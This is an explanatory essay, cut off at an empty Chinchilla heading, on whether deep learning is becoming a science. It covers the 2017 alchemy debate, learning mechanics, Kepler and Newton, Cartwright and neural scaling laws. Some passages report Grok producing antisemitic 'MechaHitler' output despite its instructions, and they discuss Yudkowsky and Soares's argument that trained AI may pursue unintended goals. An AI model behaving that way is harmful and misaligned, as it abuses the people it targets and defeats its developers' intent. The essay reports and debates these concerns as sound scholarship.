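# Scaling laws and interpretability as evidence that deep learning is becoming a science

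## The claim that deep learning is becoming a science, and who disputes it

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning behind today's chatbots, image generators and speech recognition. Its practitioners can build working systems but have mostly been unable to explain in any detail why they work. Some researchers think this is now changing. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) argues that parts of a mathematical theory are already visible. Others, many of them worried about where advanced AI is heading, think the field still resembles alchemy. They say its findings so far leave out what matters most for safety, which is what a trained system will try to bring about.

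### How developers train a neural network

A neural network is a long series of simple calculations. Numbers representing an image or text go in, pass through layers of small units called neurons, and come out as an answer. Other numbers, called weights, set how strongly each neuron in one layer affects each neuron in the next. The largest networks have hundreds of billions of weights.

A network's weights are set through training rather than by hand. The mathematics site 3Blue1Brown explains that they start as random numbers, so an untrained network given a picture of a handwritten 3 produces meaningless output. To improve the network, developers measure how bad its output is with a number called the loss. For a language model, the loss is the average surprise per token (a word or a fragment of one), where surprise is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the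 token that actually came next. A probability of 0.25 gives a surprise of −ln(0.25), or about 1.39, while a probability of 0.9 gives about 0.11.

Gradient descent is the procedure that brings the loss down. For every weight, the computer works out whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. It then moves all the weights a little way downhill and repeats the process a very large number of times. One step looks like this:

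θ_new = θ_old − η∇L(θ_old)

Here θ stands for all the weights together, L for the loss, ∇L for the list of slopes (the gradient), and η for the learning rate, which sets the step size.

Most of a language model's training is pretraining, in which the model predicts the next token across trillions of tokens of text. Developers usually follow it with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers or actions, a person or an automatic check scores them, and the training process adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Both stages act on outputs, and neither directly sets the model's goals, meaning what it steers outcomes toward across situations, including those unlike its training. Two systems with different goals could therefore earn the same scores in training and behave differently afterwards. This is a large part of why it is hard to align an AI system,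 which means getting it to have the goals and conduct its developers intend.

This is also why people say that developers "grow" such systems. Developers choose the network's architecture, the data, the objective and the rule for updating the weights, and training produces everything else. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, a page of the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contrasts this with the chess program Deep Blue. Programmers wrote Deep Blue by hand, so anyone can inspect a piece of its code and see what it does and how it relates to the rest. Someone who knows the architecture of a large language model still knows almost nothing about what any particular weight is for.

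Simon and colleagues point out that researchers can record every weight, internal signal and loss value in a network, which is more access than most sciences have to their subject. They say the obstacle to understanding networks is complexity. For the people who sell these systems, the practical result is much the same as if the networks were hidden from view. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes that some high-stakes industries avoid AI systems because "we can't fully set the limits on their behavior".

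### The alchemy charge

The comparison with alchemy became famous in December 2017 at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Ali Rahimi, then at Google, and Ben Recht had won the conference's Test of Time award for an earlier paper, and Rahimi said in his acceptance speech that "machine learning has become alchemy" (Synced, 2017). He meant that the field had accumulated tricks that worked but that few people could explain.

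A few days later, in *An Addendum to Alchemy*, Rahimi and Recht (2017) explained that they wanted researchers to run experiments as physicists do, changing one thing at a time, instead of trying things until a benchmark score went up. More mathematics was not their main demand, and they had not meant "alchemy" as an insult. One of their examples was batch normalization, a step that rescales the signals inside a network during training. It works very well, but they said they did not understand it. Another example was gradient descent. Practitioners adjust their networks until gradient descent can train them, so a better optimizer, one that reduces the training error faster, can end up with worse results on new data. In two reported cases, changing only the order in which the computer added up numbers had led training to a very different solution. They also withdrew part of a further example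 because it had turned out to be a software bug, in which a setting of 0.999 was rounded to 1 and the program divided by zero.

Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, replied in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* that the charge was insulting and, more importantly, wrong. He argued that engineering has almost always come before theory. The telescope came before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, and the airplane before aerodynamics. He thought this was because theorists prefer simple phenomena and study a complicated one only when it has become practically important. He also thought the demand for understanding had already done damage. On his account, the field dropped neural networks for more than ten years, although they worked, because there was no guarantee that training would converge, and it turned to methods that had proofs. He compared this to looking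 for lost car keys under a street light when one knows they fell somewhere else.

Rahimi answered in *Response to Yann LeCun* that the problem was more about teaching than theory. He argued that newcomers see magic because experts don't explain their work through simple experiments and simple theorems. Live Science's *Google AI Expert* describes remedies that he and several colleagues proposed the following year. They suggested deleting the parts of a new algorithm one at a time to check whether it still works, and running basic sanity tests on its results.

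The two men disagreed less than the tone suggests, since both accepted that understanding lagged behind practice. LeCun considered the lag normal. His precedents are a fair answer to the objection that working without a theory is disreputable, but they include only cases where the theory did arrive, and they don't indicate how long to expect to wait. Others had seen the same lag in fields that later matured. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), a Windows on Theory blog post by someone who teaches cryptography, compares machine learning with cryptography before Claude Shannon and the Diffie–Hellman method gave that field its foundations.

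Rahimi wrote in 2017 that alchemy was fine for a photo-sharing service, but Live Science reports him as arguing that AI had become too important in society for developers to build it so carelessly. Yudkowsky and Soares, of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, go much further and think that building advanced AI this way could kill everyone. Soares has argued that AI used to be a science, in the sense that early researchers were trying to work out a theory of cognition. They failed, and the field then found that it could make progress without one by training enormous networks on enormous datasets. He grants that people who study the insides of trained networks are laying a foundation for a future science of artificial minds. He thinks the chances of aligning an AI smarter than humans are poor without such a science, and he sees further obstacles even with one.

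This history can also support the opposite conclusion. Simon and colleagues see the success of large networks as a reason for optimism, because theorists now have working systems to measure and can quickly test their ideas by experiment. The earlier researchers wanted to understand minds, but they had no artificial system with broad abilities to test their theories on.

Yudkowsky and Soares repeat the charge in chapter 11 of their book, which covers how AI companies approach alignment and is titled *An Alchemy, Not a Science*. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, another page of the companion, they discuss Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Musk wanted a truth-seeking AI. Grok had instructions not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and it went on to call itself "MechaHitler" and make antisemitic accusations. Musk complained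 that adjusting the instructions did not help because the problem was in the underlying model. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that nobody knows how to engineer exact desires into an AI.

The episode is good evidence that a developer's written instructions failed to produce the conduct it wanted. It is weaker evidence about desires, since a program can produce vile text without pursuing any goal. The two support the larger claim partly by analogy, arguing that training that makes an AI seem friendly today may fail once the AI has new options, just as the drives that led human ancestors to eat healthy food on the savannah do not reliably do so in a world with Oreos. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object to this style of argument in *unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They call the book the nearest thing to a canonical case for AI doom, but complain that it offers vague theory, parables and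 analogies instead of evidence. Kraus (2025), who reviewed the book in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, also does not consider the matter settled.

The meaning of "alchemy" also changed between 2017 and 2025. Rahimi and Recht wanted to know why training methods work, and good controlled experiments would have largely satisfied them. Yudkowsky and Soares want to know what a trained system will pursue. Even a complete explanation of training methods, including batch normalization, would not resolve their complaint.

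### The case that a theory is coming

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* appeared in April 2026 with fourteen authors, most of them at American universities and research institutes. By a scientific theory they mean one that characterizes the important properties of the training process, of a network's internal representations, of its final weights and of its performance. They call the theory they expect "learning mechanics", because it would deal with how a network moves through the space of possible weights much as mechanics deals with how objects move through physical space. They offer five lines of evidence:

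- Some simplified networks have exact mathematical solutions, and these show behavior that also appears in realistic networks, such as learning the strongest patterns in the data first.
- Theorists can simplify a network by treating it as infinitely wide, and this led them to two distinct kinds of training, one in which the network's internal features barely move and one in which they adapt to the data.
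- A few simple formulas describe large-scale quantities, above all the scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to its size, its data and the computing power spent on it.
- Researchers have begun to understand training settings such as the learning rate well enough to tune them on a small, cheap model and carry them over to a large one.
- Networks with different designs, and even networks trained on different kinds of data, often arrive at similar internal representations, though how similar they look depends on the measure.

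The title is a forecast, but Simon and colleagues acknowledge that training and using large models "remains more alchemy than science". They say theory plays little part in daily practice, and no framework can yet reliably predict the exponents in the scaling laws before someone measures them. They answer the complaint that decades of work have produced no theory by arguing that major sciences have usually taken several decades to develop. They list ten open problems that they expect learning mechanics to solve in the next ten years.

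They also suggest that deep learning can be studied at three levels, which they compare to physics, biology and psychology. Their theory, learning mechanics, is the physics. Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to find the features and algorithms inside a trained network that produce its behavior, is the biology, and they consider it still largely qualitative. The psychology covers a model's capabilities, personality and goals, and they place this level farthest from their own theory. This is an important concession, because it means that the most ambitious recent statement of the case that deep learning is becoming a science offers no theory of goals. They do hope their work will help interpretability researchers, who are closer to the question.

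### The two arguments

The case for a science in the making draws on more than learning mechanics. It also takes in the mechanisms that interpretability researchers have found and the study of how such mechanisms form during training. Put as an argument, it runs:

1. Lawful prediction, discovered mechanisms and an account of development are the marks of a science.
2. Deep learning now has early forms of all three.
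3. So deep learning is leaving its prescientific phase.

The reply runs:

1. What deep learning has are regularities without a theory.
2. These regularities concern loss and local computations. They do not concern goals.
3. Alignment needs knowledge of goals.
4. So the regularities do not supply what alignment needs.

Both conclusions can be true, which resolves much of the dispute. A field can be leaving its prescientific phase and still have nothing useful to offer about goals. The two sides directly disagree about how much a regularity is worth before anyone can derive it from deeper principles. Simon and colleagues welcome the comparison with early physics and list Kepler's laws among the empirical laws that came before their explanation. Their opponents can use the same example to show how much was still missing before anyone could explain those laws.

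The reply also doesn't need the premise that there is no theory, because its conclusion follows from the other two premises alone. Deriving every scaling law from first principles would explain the loss, but it wouldn't help someone worried about goals unless the derivation also covered goals. Conversely, a dependable regularity about which kinds of training produce which goals would be valuable for alignment even if nobody could explain it.

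The premise that the findings do not concern goals therefore needs the most testing, and it is an empirical claim about a body of work that is still growing. Whether alignment requires knowledge of goals is also debatable. One of Amodei's more modest hopes for interpretability is that it will better bound the range of errors a system can make, which might be enough for many uses. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that bounds established on today's systems will not hold for an AI that can invent new technology and create options it never had in training.

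The argument that deep learning is becoming a science relies heavily on the words "early forms". Predictions of loss, descriptions of circuits (connected features or components that together carry out an identifiable computation) and studies of training are at different stages of maturity, and success in one does not show that the others are sound. The claim also depends partly on how the word "science" is used. A critic who reserves the word for fields with an explanatory theory can reject the claim without disputing any of the measurements.

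### Why the dispute matters for a halt

Yudkowsky and Soares want the world to stop the race toward superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human intelligence. The charge that deep learning is alchemy supports that demand. If the people building these systems cannot predict what the systems will pursue, they also have trouble telling a sound alignment plan from an unsound one. Yudkowsky and Soares think this would remain true if an AI wrote the plan, and that more money and more careful engineers would not fix it.

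They do not think the ignorance is permanent. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable* argues that intelligence has regularities that people can come to understand, as they came to understand fire, though they allow that a system like ChatGPT might stay hard to understand even after decades of study. They say their core case for danger does not depend on whether a mature science is possible. That possibility matters mainly for what should happen after a halt, because people could use the time to develop the science and then solve alignment.

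Evidence that the science is already emerging could therefore weaken or strengthen their position. If researchers were learning to read and shape systems' goals as fast as companies build stronger systems, the argument from ignorance would lose much of its force. If a science of loss arrives first, their position could become stronger. The practical benefits Simon and colleagues hope for include faster training and better performance for the same computing power, which would help developers build more capable systems whether or not anyone could say what goals those systems had. They also hope the science will help governments, since it is hard to regulate a technology that nobody can clearly describe.

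## Empirical laws and explanatory theories: what Kepler had and what Newton added

The word "science" can describe how a community of researchers works or what it can predict, explain and do. Deep learning looks more mature by some of these standards than by others.

### Kuhn's stages

The best-known account of how a field matures comes from *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) by Thomas Kuhn, a physicist who became a historian and philosopher of science. Kuhn described an early period in which rival schools disagree about which problems matter and what would count as a solution, so each author has to argue for the foundations again. His example was the study of light before Newton. The period ends when someone produces an achievement so impressive, which Kuhn called a paradigm, that other researchers stop arguing about foundations and build on it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia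 of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, the function of a paradigm is to supply scientists with puzzles and the tools to solve them. Kuhn called this puzzle-solving normal science. It continues until a new paradigm overturns the old one.

Deep learning seems to be in both stages at once. Practitioners share a few architectures, train nearly all of them by some version of gradient descent, and compare results on agreed benchmarks, which Simon and colleagues credit with much of the last decade's progress. These shared practices look a lot like normal science, or at least normal engineering. Theorists have less in common. Some approach deep learning through statistics and others through information theory, physics or neuroscience. These approaches begin from different questions, although Simon and colleagues consider them complementary. Simon and colleagues also write that a theory with all the virtues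 they hope for would be "paradigm-setting", which implies that theorists don't have a paradigm yet.

Kuhn's stages measure agreement, and researchers can agree on something false. For centuries astronomers shared the methods and puzzles of Ptolemy's system, which put the Earth at the center and described the planets' paths with epicycles, circles moving along other circles. Vardanian points out in *LLM Epicycles* that enough circles can reproduce any periodic motion, and that the system was accurate enough to guide calendars and navigation for over a millennium.

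### Prediction, explanation and control

Researchers in a field may have any of four abilities, which are worth assessing separately. They may be able to predict the next measurement, provided it resembles earlier ones. They may be able to explain a regularity, which means deriving it from deeper principles and working out from those principles where it should fail. They may be able to predict new kinds of cases that nobody has measured. And they may have control, meaning that they can bring about the results they want. Fields often gain a later ability on this list without having an earlier one.

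Boyle's law, which Robert Boyle published in 1662, is a case of prediction without explanation. For a fixed amount of gas at a constant temperature, pressure times volume stays the same, so halving the volume doubles the pressure. People used the rule for about two centuries before most physicists accepted the kinetic theory of gases, which explains it. In this theory, a gas consists of moving molecules, and its pressure comes from their impacts on the walls of the container. In half the space, they hit each patch of wall twice as often. The theory also shows that Boyle's law should break down in gases so dense that the molecules' size and their attraction to one another matter. James Clerk Maxwell used the theory to make a new prediction, that the viscosity of a gas does not depend on its density. The result surprised him, and experiments confirmed it.

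People could control steam engines before they could explain them. Thomas Newcomen had a working engine in 1712, but thermodynamics took shape only around 1850. LeCun cites this precedent, as do Simon and colleagues. Among other things, the theory added an upper limit on efficiency. No engine can turn more than the fraction 1 − T_cold/T_hot of its heat into work, with both temperatures in kelvins. For steam at 100°C and a condenser at 30°C, the limit is 1 − 303/373, or about 19 percent. An inventor who did not know this might have kept trying to reach 30 percent at the same temperatures.

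Scientists can also explain a phenomenon without being able to predict or control it. Geologists can explain earthquakes by the movement of tectonic plates, but they cannot give the date of the next large one or prevent it.

Research on scaling laws has followed roughly the same order as the study of gases. In *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021), Rosenfeld began by showing that such laws govern the error of image classifiers and language models. He then argued that this predictability could guide design, which researchers had mostly done by trial and error, and only after that examined where the laws come from.

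### Kepler's three laws

Johannes Kepler worked from the planetary positions that Tycho Brahe had recorded over decades. He published two laws in 1609 and another in 1619:

1. Each planet moves in an ellipse, with the Sun at one focus.
2. An imaginary line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, so a planet moves faster when it is closer to the Sun.
3. The square of a planet's period (the time it takes to go around the Sun) is proportional to the cube of its average distance from the Sun.

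If one measures the period T in years and the distance a in astronomical units, where one unit is the Earth's average distance from the Sun, the relation between period and distance becomes simply

T² = a³

Mars is 1.524 astronomical units from the Sun. The cube of 1.524 is about 3.54, and the square root of 3.54 is about 1.88. Mars should therefore take about 1.88 years, or 687 days, to go around the Sun, which matches its observed orbital period.

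Kepler's ellipses left much less room for adjustment than epicycles, because an astronomer whose epicycles didn't match the observations could always add another circle. Kepler had already abandoned an earlier model of Mars's orbit because it missed the positions Brahe recorded by 8 arcminutes, about a quarter of the width of the full moon.

But the laws only described what he had found. They don't explain why orbits are ellipses or why the relation between distance and period involves a cube. They also don't specify where they stop working. For the Moon, which orbits 0.00257 astronomical units from the Earth, T² = a³ gives a period of about 69 minutes, but the actual period is 27.3 days. The relation has the same form in other systems, and Kepler himself noticed that Jupiter's moons obey it. However, each system has its own constant, which Kepler could measure but had no way to calculate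 in advance.

### What Newton added

Isaac Newton published his derivation in 1687. It needed two ingredients, as Derman, in *The Limitations of Machine Learning in Finding the Laws of Nature*, emphasizes. A law for the strength of gravity is useless by itself, because one also has to know how a force changes a body's motion. For a circular orbit, the argument takes two lines. The pull of gravity on a planet of mass m, at distance r from a Sun of mass M, must equal the force that keeps the planet moving in a circle at speed v:

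GMm/r² = mv²/r

Here G is a constant of nature. The planet covers the circumference 2πr in time T, so v = 2πr/T. Substituting this and rearranging gives

T² = (4π²/GM) r³

This is Kepler's relation between period and distance, and its cube comes from the square in the law of gravity. If gravity weakened with the cube of the distance instead, the same steps would give a fourth power. The derivation also shows which assumptions each of Kepler's findings depends on. A planet would sweep out equal areas in equal times under any force directed at the Sun, however the force varied with distance, but the ellipse with the Sun at a focus depends on the inverse square.

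The constant that Kepler had to measure depends on the mass of the central body, so it can be used to work out how heavy the Sun is, which Kepler's laws alone could not do. The Sun is about 389 times as far from the Earth as the Moon is. The Moon orbits the Earth in 27.3 days, and the Earth orbits the Sun in 365.25. Applying the formula to both orbits gives a ratio of masses of 389³ × (27.3/365.25)², so the Sun is about 330,000 times as massive as the Earth.

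Newton's theory also explains why planets deviate from Kepler's laws. The laws are exact only for a single planet so light that the Sun does not move in response to it. In Newton's full version of the third law, the combined mass of the Sun and planet, M + m, replaces the Sun's mass, M. Jupiter has about a thousandth of the Sun's mass, so this correction shortens its predicted period of nearly twelve years by about two days. The planets also pull on one another, so none of their orbits is a perfect ellipse.

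Newton's theory also applied to new kinds of case. Kepler had thought that comets travel in straight lines. Edmond Halley used Newton's methods to argue that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 were a single object, which would return around the end of 1758. Alexis Clairaut and two colleagues calculated that the pull of Jupiter and Saturn would delay it by 618 days, and it passed closest to the Sun in March 1759, about a month before the date they had given. The same theory explains tides, which arise because the Moon pulls harder on the near side of the Earth than on the far side. This difference falls with the cube of the distance. The Sun has about 27 million times the Moon's mass but is about 389 times as far away, so its effect on the tides is a little under half of the Moon's.

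The most famous success was Neptune. By the 1840s Uranus had drifted from its calculated path, and Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams each calculated where an unseen planet would have to be to cause this. In September 1846 Johann Galle found Neptune within a degree of Le Verrier's predicted position. Le Verrier then tried the same method on Mercury, whose orbit rotates slightly more than Newton's theory predicts, by 43 arcseconds per century. He proposed another unseen planet, but there was none, and the discrepancy remained unexplained until Albert Einstein's general relativity in 1915. So an explanatory theory can fail as well, though Newton's was precise enough for astronomers to notice the failure.

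### Reading the comparison both ways

Simon and colleagues list Snell, Boyle, Hooke, Faraday, Ohm, Poiseuille and Planck alongside Kepler as precedents. They treat the scaling laws as a further case and write that the predictability of loss "strongly suggests that a simple underlying explanation remains to be found".

Like LeCun's precedents, the list contains only successes, so it leaves out the Titius–Bode law. This eighteenth-century rule gives the planets' distances from the Sun as 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ astronomical units, with n = 0 for Venus, 1 for the Earth and 2 for Mars. It gave 19.6 for Uranus, which astronomers later discovered at 19.2, and 2.8 for a gap where they later found the asteroid Ceres. But it gave 38.8 for Neptune, whose true distance is 30.1. Nobody has found a generally accepted derivation, and the fit may be largely a coincidence. The scaling laws are unlikely to be a coincidence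 of this sort, because they rest on far more data than a handful of planets, but their good fit does not guarantee that a simple explanation exists.

In the skeptics' view, deep learning has empirical laws like Kepler's but no theory like Newton's to explain them, and people are building ever larger systems anyway. Yet Yudkowsky and Soares accept much of the optimists' reasoning. When they compare intelligence with fire in the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they too infer an underlying cause from a repeated pattern, but they deny that anyone is close to finding that cause.

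The skeptics don't insist on a theory as beautiful as Newton's. A commenter defending Soares's essay *AI as a Science and Three Obstacles to Alignment Strategies* writes that the field lacks even "an inelegant ability to predict or explain" how particular systems do what they do, and compares machine learning to ancient cookery and medicine. Kepler did well by this standard, because he could predict where a particular planet would be, which was what astronomers wanted to know. Scaling laws predict a model's average loss over a large body of text, which few people care about for its own sake.

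Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, make a similar complaint. They accept that the power-law claim about loss is falsifiable, since loss could stop falling as computing power grows. But they call it "empirically uninteresting" unless lower loss is linked to greater ability. This somewhat understates the laws' usefulness, because engineers use them to choose the size of a model and its dataset, as Rushing and Gomez-Lavin describe. But the complaint is fair when applied to what we can learn from the laws about the resulting system.

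Newton's work gives the optimists a better argument than the list of precedents does. His derivation of Kepler's laws relied on mass and force, which also govern the tides, a subject Kepler's laws did not address. A derivation of the scaling laws might similarly have to account for what a network learns and in what order, which could help answer questions unrelated to loss. But it might involve only the statistics of text, and then it would help much less.

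### Where the comparison breaks down

Unlike Kepler, who did not know what moved the planets, deep learning researchers wrote the update rule themselves and can record every weight it changes, so they already have what Simon and colleagues call the "equations of motion". In this respect, Boyle's law is a closer precedent than Kepler's laws. Newton's laws of motion were available from 1687, and physicists could in principle have applied them to every molecule in a jar of gas. Deriving the gas's behavior from those laws took much longer, because physicists had to work out which averages mattered and how to ignore everything else. Deep learning theorists face a similar task with billions of weights.

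Their equations also include the loss, which depends on the training data, and nobody has yet found a simple way to describe natural data well. Physicists working on gases could assume that the molecules were small, identical and moving at random, but we have no equally safe assumption about the text of the internet. Simon and colleagues include a theory of natural data among their open problems.

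Another difference is that Kepler had six planets and could not rerun the solar system with a heavier Sun, whereas a deep learning researcher can train the same network a hundred times and change one setting each time. This ought to make regularities easier to find and wrong explanations easier to reject. The advantage is greatest for small networks, but the largest models most need explaining. Rosenfeld complains that the rising cost of computation concentrates research in organizations with large resources.

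### Cartwright's case for the humbler laws

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright disputes part of what this comparison has assumed so far, that Newton's law is simply better than Kepler's. In *Do the Laws of Physics State the Facts?*, an essay in her book *How the Laws of Physics Lie* (1983), she argues that the laws that explain the most are not the ones that describe the world accurately. Her main example is gravitation. As a description of the force between any two bodies, Newton's formula is false, because many bodies also carry an electric charge. Between the electrons and protons of an atom, the electric force is far stronger than gravity, and the actual force is nothing like GMm/r². Adding "if no other forces are at work" makes the law true, but it then no longer covers the complicated situations that people wanted it to explain.

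The natural reply is that gravity and electricity each produce a force and the two add up. Cartwright answers that only the total force really occurs, and that the separate forces are just part of the calculation. Many readers will find this hard to accept. She also argues, more practically, that outside mechanics there is seldom a general rule for adding causes together. An engineering colleague of hers estimated that the available methods of statistical mechanics could not handle 90 percent of engineering systems. Engineers relied instead on empirical laws, which she calls phenomenological laws, such as Fick's law for diffusion, Fourier's for heat and Ohm's for electric current.

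If Cartwright is right, calling the scaling laws "merely" empirical is no criticism. Engineers rely mostly on laws of that kind. But her examples also show how easily such laws fail. Fick's law relates the flow of a substance in a mixture to differences in its concentration, and it holds only while nothing else drives the flow. Differences in temperature also cause a flow, and the correction for combining these two causes does not carry over to other combinations. Snell's law of refraction, one of the precedents that Simon and colleagues list, gives a single refracted ray. But Cartwright notes that most materials are optically anisotropic (their optical properties depend on direction), and light entering them forms two rays.

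In a later paper, *Where do laws of nature come from?*, Cartwright argues that laws hold only where a stable arrangement of parts operates repeatedly in the right conditions. She calls such an arrangement a nomological machine. The Sun and planets form one naturally, because the Sun far outweighs the planets and little disturbs them. People have to build most others, for example in laboratories. A training run fits this description well. Developers fix the architecture, the data, the objective and the optimizer, so it isn't surprising that the loss behaves regularly as long as they keep to that arrangement. This regularity is weak evidence about how a system will behave outside the arrangement.

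Carl Hoefer defends the orthodox view that all physical phenomena accord with universal laws, arguing that the history and present state of physics provide strong and varied evidence for it. The discovery of Neptune favors his side, because a formula that only organized known facts conveniently would have been unlikely to locate an unknown planet. In the interview *How the Laws of Physics Still Lie*, Walmsley told Cartwright that people had taken her book as an attack on realism. She replied that she was disputing only the truth of certain very abstract principles. One can agree with Hoefer about physics and still take her warning about empirical laws seriously.

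### Biology without a Newton

Deep learning may also never get a unifying theory like Newton's, just as biology hasn't. Natural selection, genetics and the structure of DNA came from different people over about a century, and no short set of equations yields the anatomy of a fish. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart concluded that biology has no genuine laws because its generalizations have exceptions, like an engineer's rules of thumb about radios. Cartwright replies that if this makes a science second-rate, physics is worse off, since biological generalizations are at least mostly true. She quotes a textbook's statement that the American knife fish hides by day and comes out at night. Streetlight, a contributor to an online philosophy forum, quotes another of her essays, which suggests that biology has what it takes to describe nature and put the knowledge to use.

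A science of this sort could be very useful for alignment, as medicine is for health. Its findings would describe particular mechanisms in particular systems and would have exceptions. Whether that is good enough depends on how much harm an exception could do. A safety method that works on most superintelligent systems might not be good enough, even though a drug that works for most patients is a success.

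Simon and colleagues want both kinds of science, so they divide the subject into a physics, a biology and a psychology. They compare these levels roughly to those of the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished the physical implementation of a computation, the algorithm it follows and what it computes. Nobody knows how to write down a mathematical function that tells dogs from cats by their pixels, which is why people train networks to do it. A theory built from equations will therefore have trouble with questions of meaning, so the subject needs more than one level. Simon and colleagues hope such a theory can instead explain how the mechanisms that interpretability studies arose, as evolution does in biology.

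In the older sciences, success at one level did not bring success at the next. Newton's mechanics is more than three hundred years old, and nobody can use it to work out what a person wants. People can also make predictions at the upper level without a theory of the lower one. Yudkowsky and Soares remark that your mother can predict your behavior better than the best formal models of brains can. They take this as evidence that human psychology has a structure that researchers could make explicit. The same might be true of a language model's character, although a mother's predictions rest on knowing her child for years and having a similar mind.

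### Seven standards for a theory

Simon and colleagues list seven qualities they want learning mechanics to have. These qualities are useful for judging the evidence, and applying them to Kepler and Newton shows how demanding they are.

| Quality | What it requires of learning mechanics | Kepler's laws | Newton's mechanics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamental | It starts from a first-principles description of training, and eventually explains any assumptions made along the way | No | Yes for orbits, though Newton gave no cause for gravity itself |
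| Mathematical | It makes unambiguous quantitative statements | Yes | Yes |
| Predictive | Simple, repeatable measurements support its claims | Yes, for known planets | Yes, including a planet nobody had seen |
| Comprehensive | It covers the training process, hidden representations and final weights in one picture, without trying to describe everything | No, planetary orbits only | Orbits, comets, tides and falling bodies |
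| Intuitive | It is simple and makes the subject less mysterious | Simple, but unexplained | Mostly, though many contemporaries disliked a force acting across empty space |
| Useful | It reduces the tuning of training settings, helps people design datasets and gives AI safety work a rigorous foundation | For tables of planetary positions | For much of engineering |
| Humble | It is explicit about what it cannot describe | No | In part: it gives the size of planetary disturbances, but not its own error for Mercury |

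Goals do not appear on the list. The nearest item is the hope of a foundation for safety work, which comes under usefulness.

Humility about a theory's limits may matter most to people worried about safety, because a theory is much safer to rely on when its users know where it stops working. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a car's differential, the gears that let two wheels turn at different speeds. Someone who understands the gears can predict how they will turn while they interlock properly, and also knows that the prediction will fail once the teeth wear down. Simon and colleagues expect learning mechanics to break down in many small-scale, handcrafted or otherwise special cases, and they accept this in exchange for a simple picture elsewhere. But Yudkowsky and Soares fear systems at the other end of the range, which are larger and more capable than any that researchers have measured.

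## Scaling laws: how loss is predicted before training

Developers can usually afford to train their largest model only once, so they want to know beforehand how well it will do. They train a series of smaller models, fit a formula called a scaling law to the losses, and use it to estimate the large model's loss. The case for deep learning as a young science relies heavily on these estimates, which are among the most precise predictions the field has.

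### Power laws and straight lines

In a power law, one quantity is proportional to a fixed power of another. Kepler's T² = a³ is an example, with a power of 1.5. In a scaling law the power is negative, because the loss falls as the scale goes up:

L = k/x^α

Here x can be the number of weights (which this literature calls parameters), the number of training tokens, or the total amount of calculation spent on training, known as compute. Researchers find the constants k and α by fitting. Taking the logarithm of both sides gives

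log L = log k − α log x

so a graph of log L against log x is a straight line with slope −α. Each doubling of x multiplies the loss by the same factor, 2^−α. If α is 0.076, this factor is 0.95. A doubling then removes about 5 percent of the loss, and it would take about 9,000 times as many parameters to halve it.

Text can't be predicted perfectly, so no model can reach a loss of zero. Many formulas include a constant floor, E, and only the part of the loss above the floor follows a power law. A graph of the total loss bends gently as it approaches the floor. This makes extrapolation harder, because curves with different floors can fit the same points but predict different losses at larger scales.

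### From Baidu's learning curves to OpenAI's laws

*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), by Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu, did much to establish that such lines exist across deep learning. The researchers split large datasets into portions, each about twice the size of the one before, and searched for the model size that did best on separate test data for each portion. They covered six kinds of network in translation, language modeling, image recognition and speech recognition, using about 50 years of processor time.

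Error fell as a power of the amount of data in all four areas. The exponents mostly lay between 0.07 and 0.35, while existing theory had mostly given 0.5 or 1. Language models improved most slowly, with an exponent of about 0.066 for models that predict whole words. Better network designs reduced the error but did not increase the exponent. The power law did not hold with very little data, when the networks could only guess. Hestness and colleagues also expected the error to level off once there was enough data, although they did not reach that point on any real task.

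Some of their models had a higher loss than the line predicted when trained on the larger portions of data. They attributed this to poor training settings, and raising the batch size (the amount of data used in each update) and the learning rate usually closed much of the gap. Le Verrier had reasoned similarly when he attributed irregularities in Uranus's orbit to an unseen planet instead of doubting Newton's law. This reasoning is fair if the adjustment can fail to close the gap, as it could here. But it means the law describes well-tuned networks, so a single bad result does little to refute it.

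Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, most of them at OpenAI, extended the method to transformers, the architecture behind most current language models. Their models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and their datasets from 22 million tokens to 23 billion. They found a separate power law for each resource, which held when the other resources were plentiful:

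| Resource | Exponent | Loss remaining after a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 84 percent |
| Training tokens | 0.095 | 80 percent |
| Compute, divided optimally | 0.050 | 89 percent |

The shape of the network hardly affected the loss. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. The parameter counts left out the embeddings, the tables that turn tokens into numbers, because the lines were much cleaner without them.

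Kaplan and colleagues concluded from these laws that extra compute should go mainly toward larger models. The best number of parameters grew as compute to the power 0.73, and the number of training tokens only as compute to the power 0.27.

They also noticed that their laws could not all hold forever. If data grows that slowly, the law for data allows the loss to fall only as compute to the power −0.03, but the law for compute has it falling faster, as compute to the power −0.05. The two lines must eventually cross, and beyond that point the law for compute predicts a lower loss than the law for data allows. They estimated that the lines cross at about a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, with a loss near 1.7, and warned that the numbers of parameters and tokens could be off by a factor of ten either way. This estimate could only be as accurate as the fitted lines it came from.

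### The Chinchilla formula

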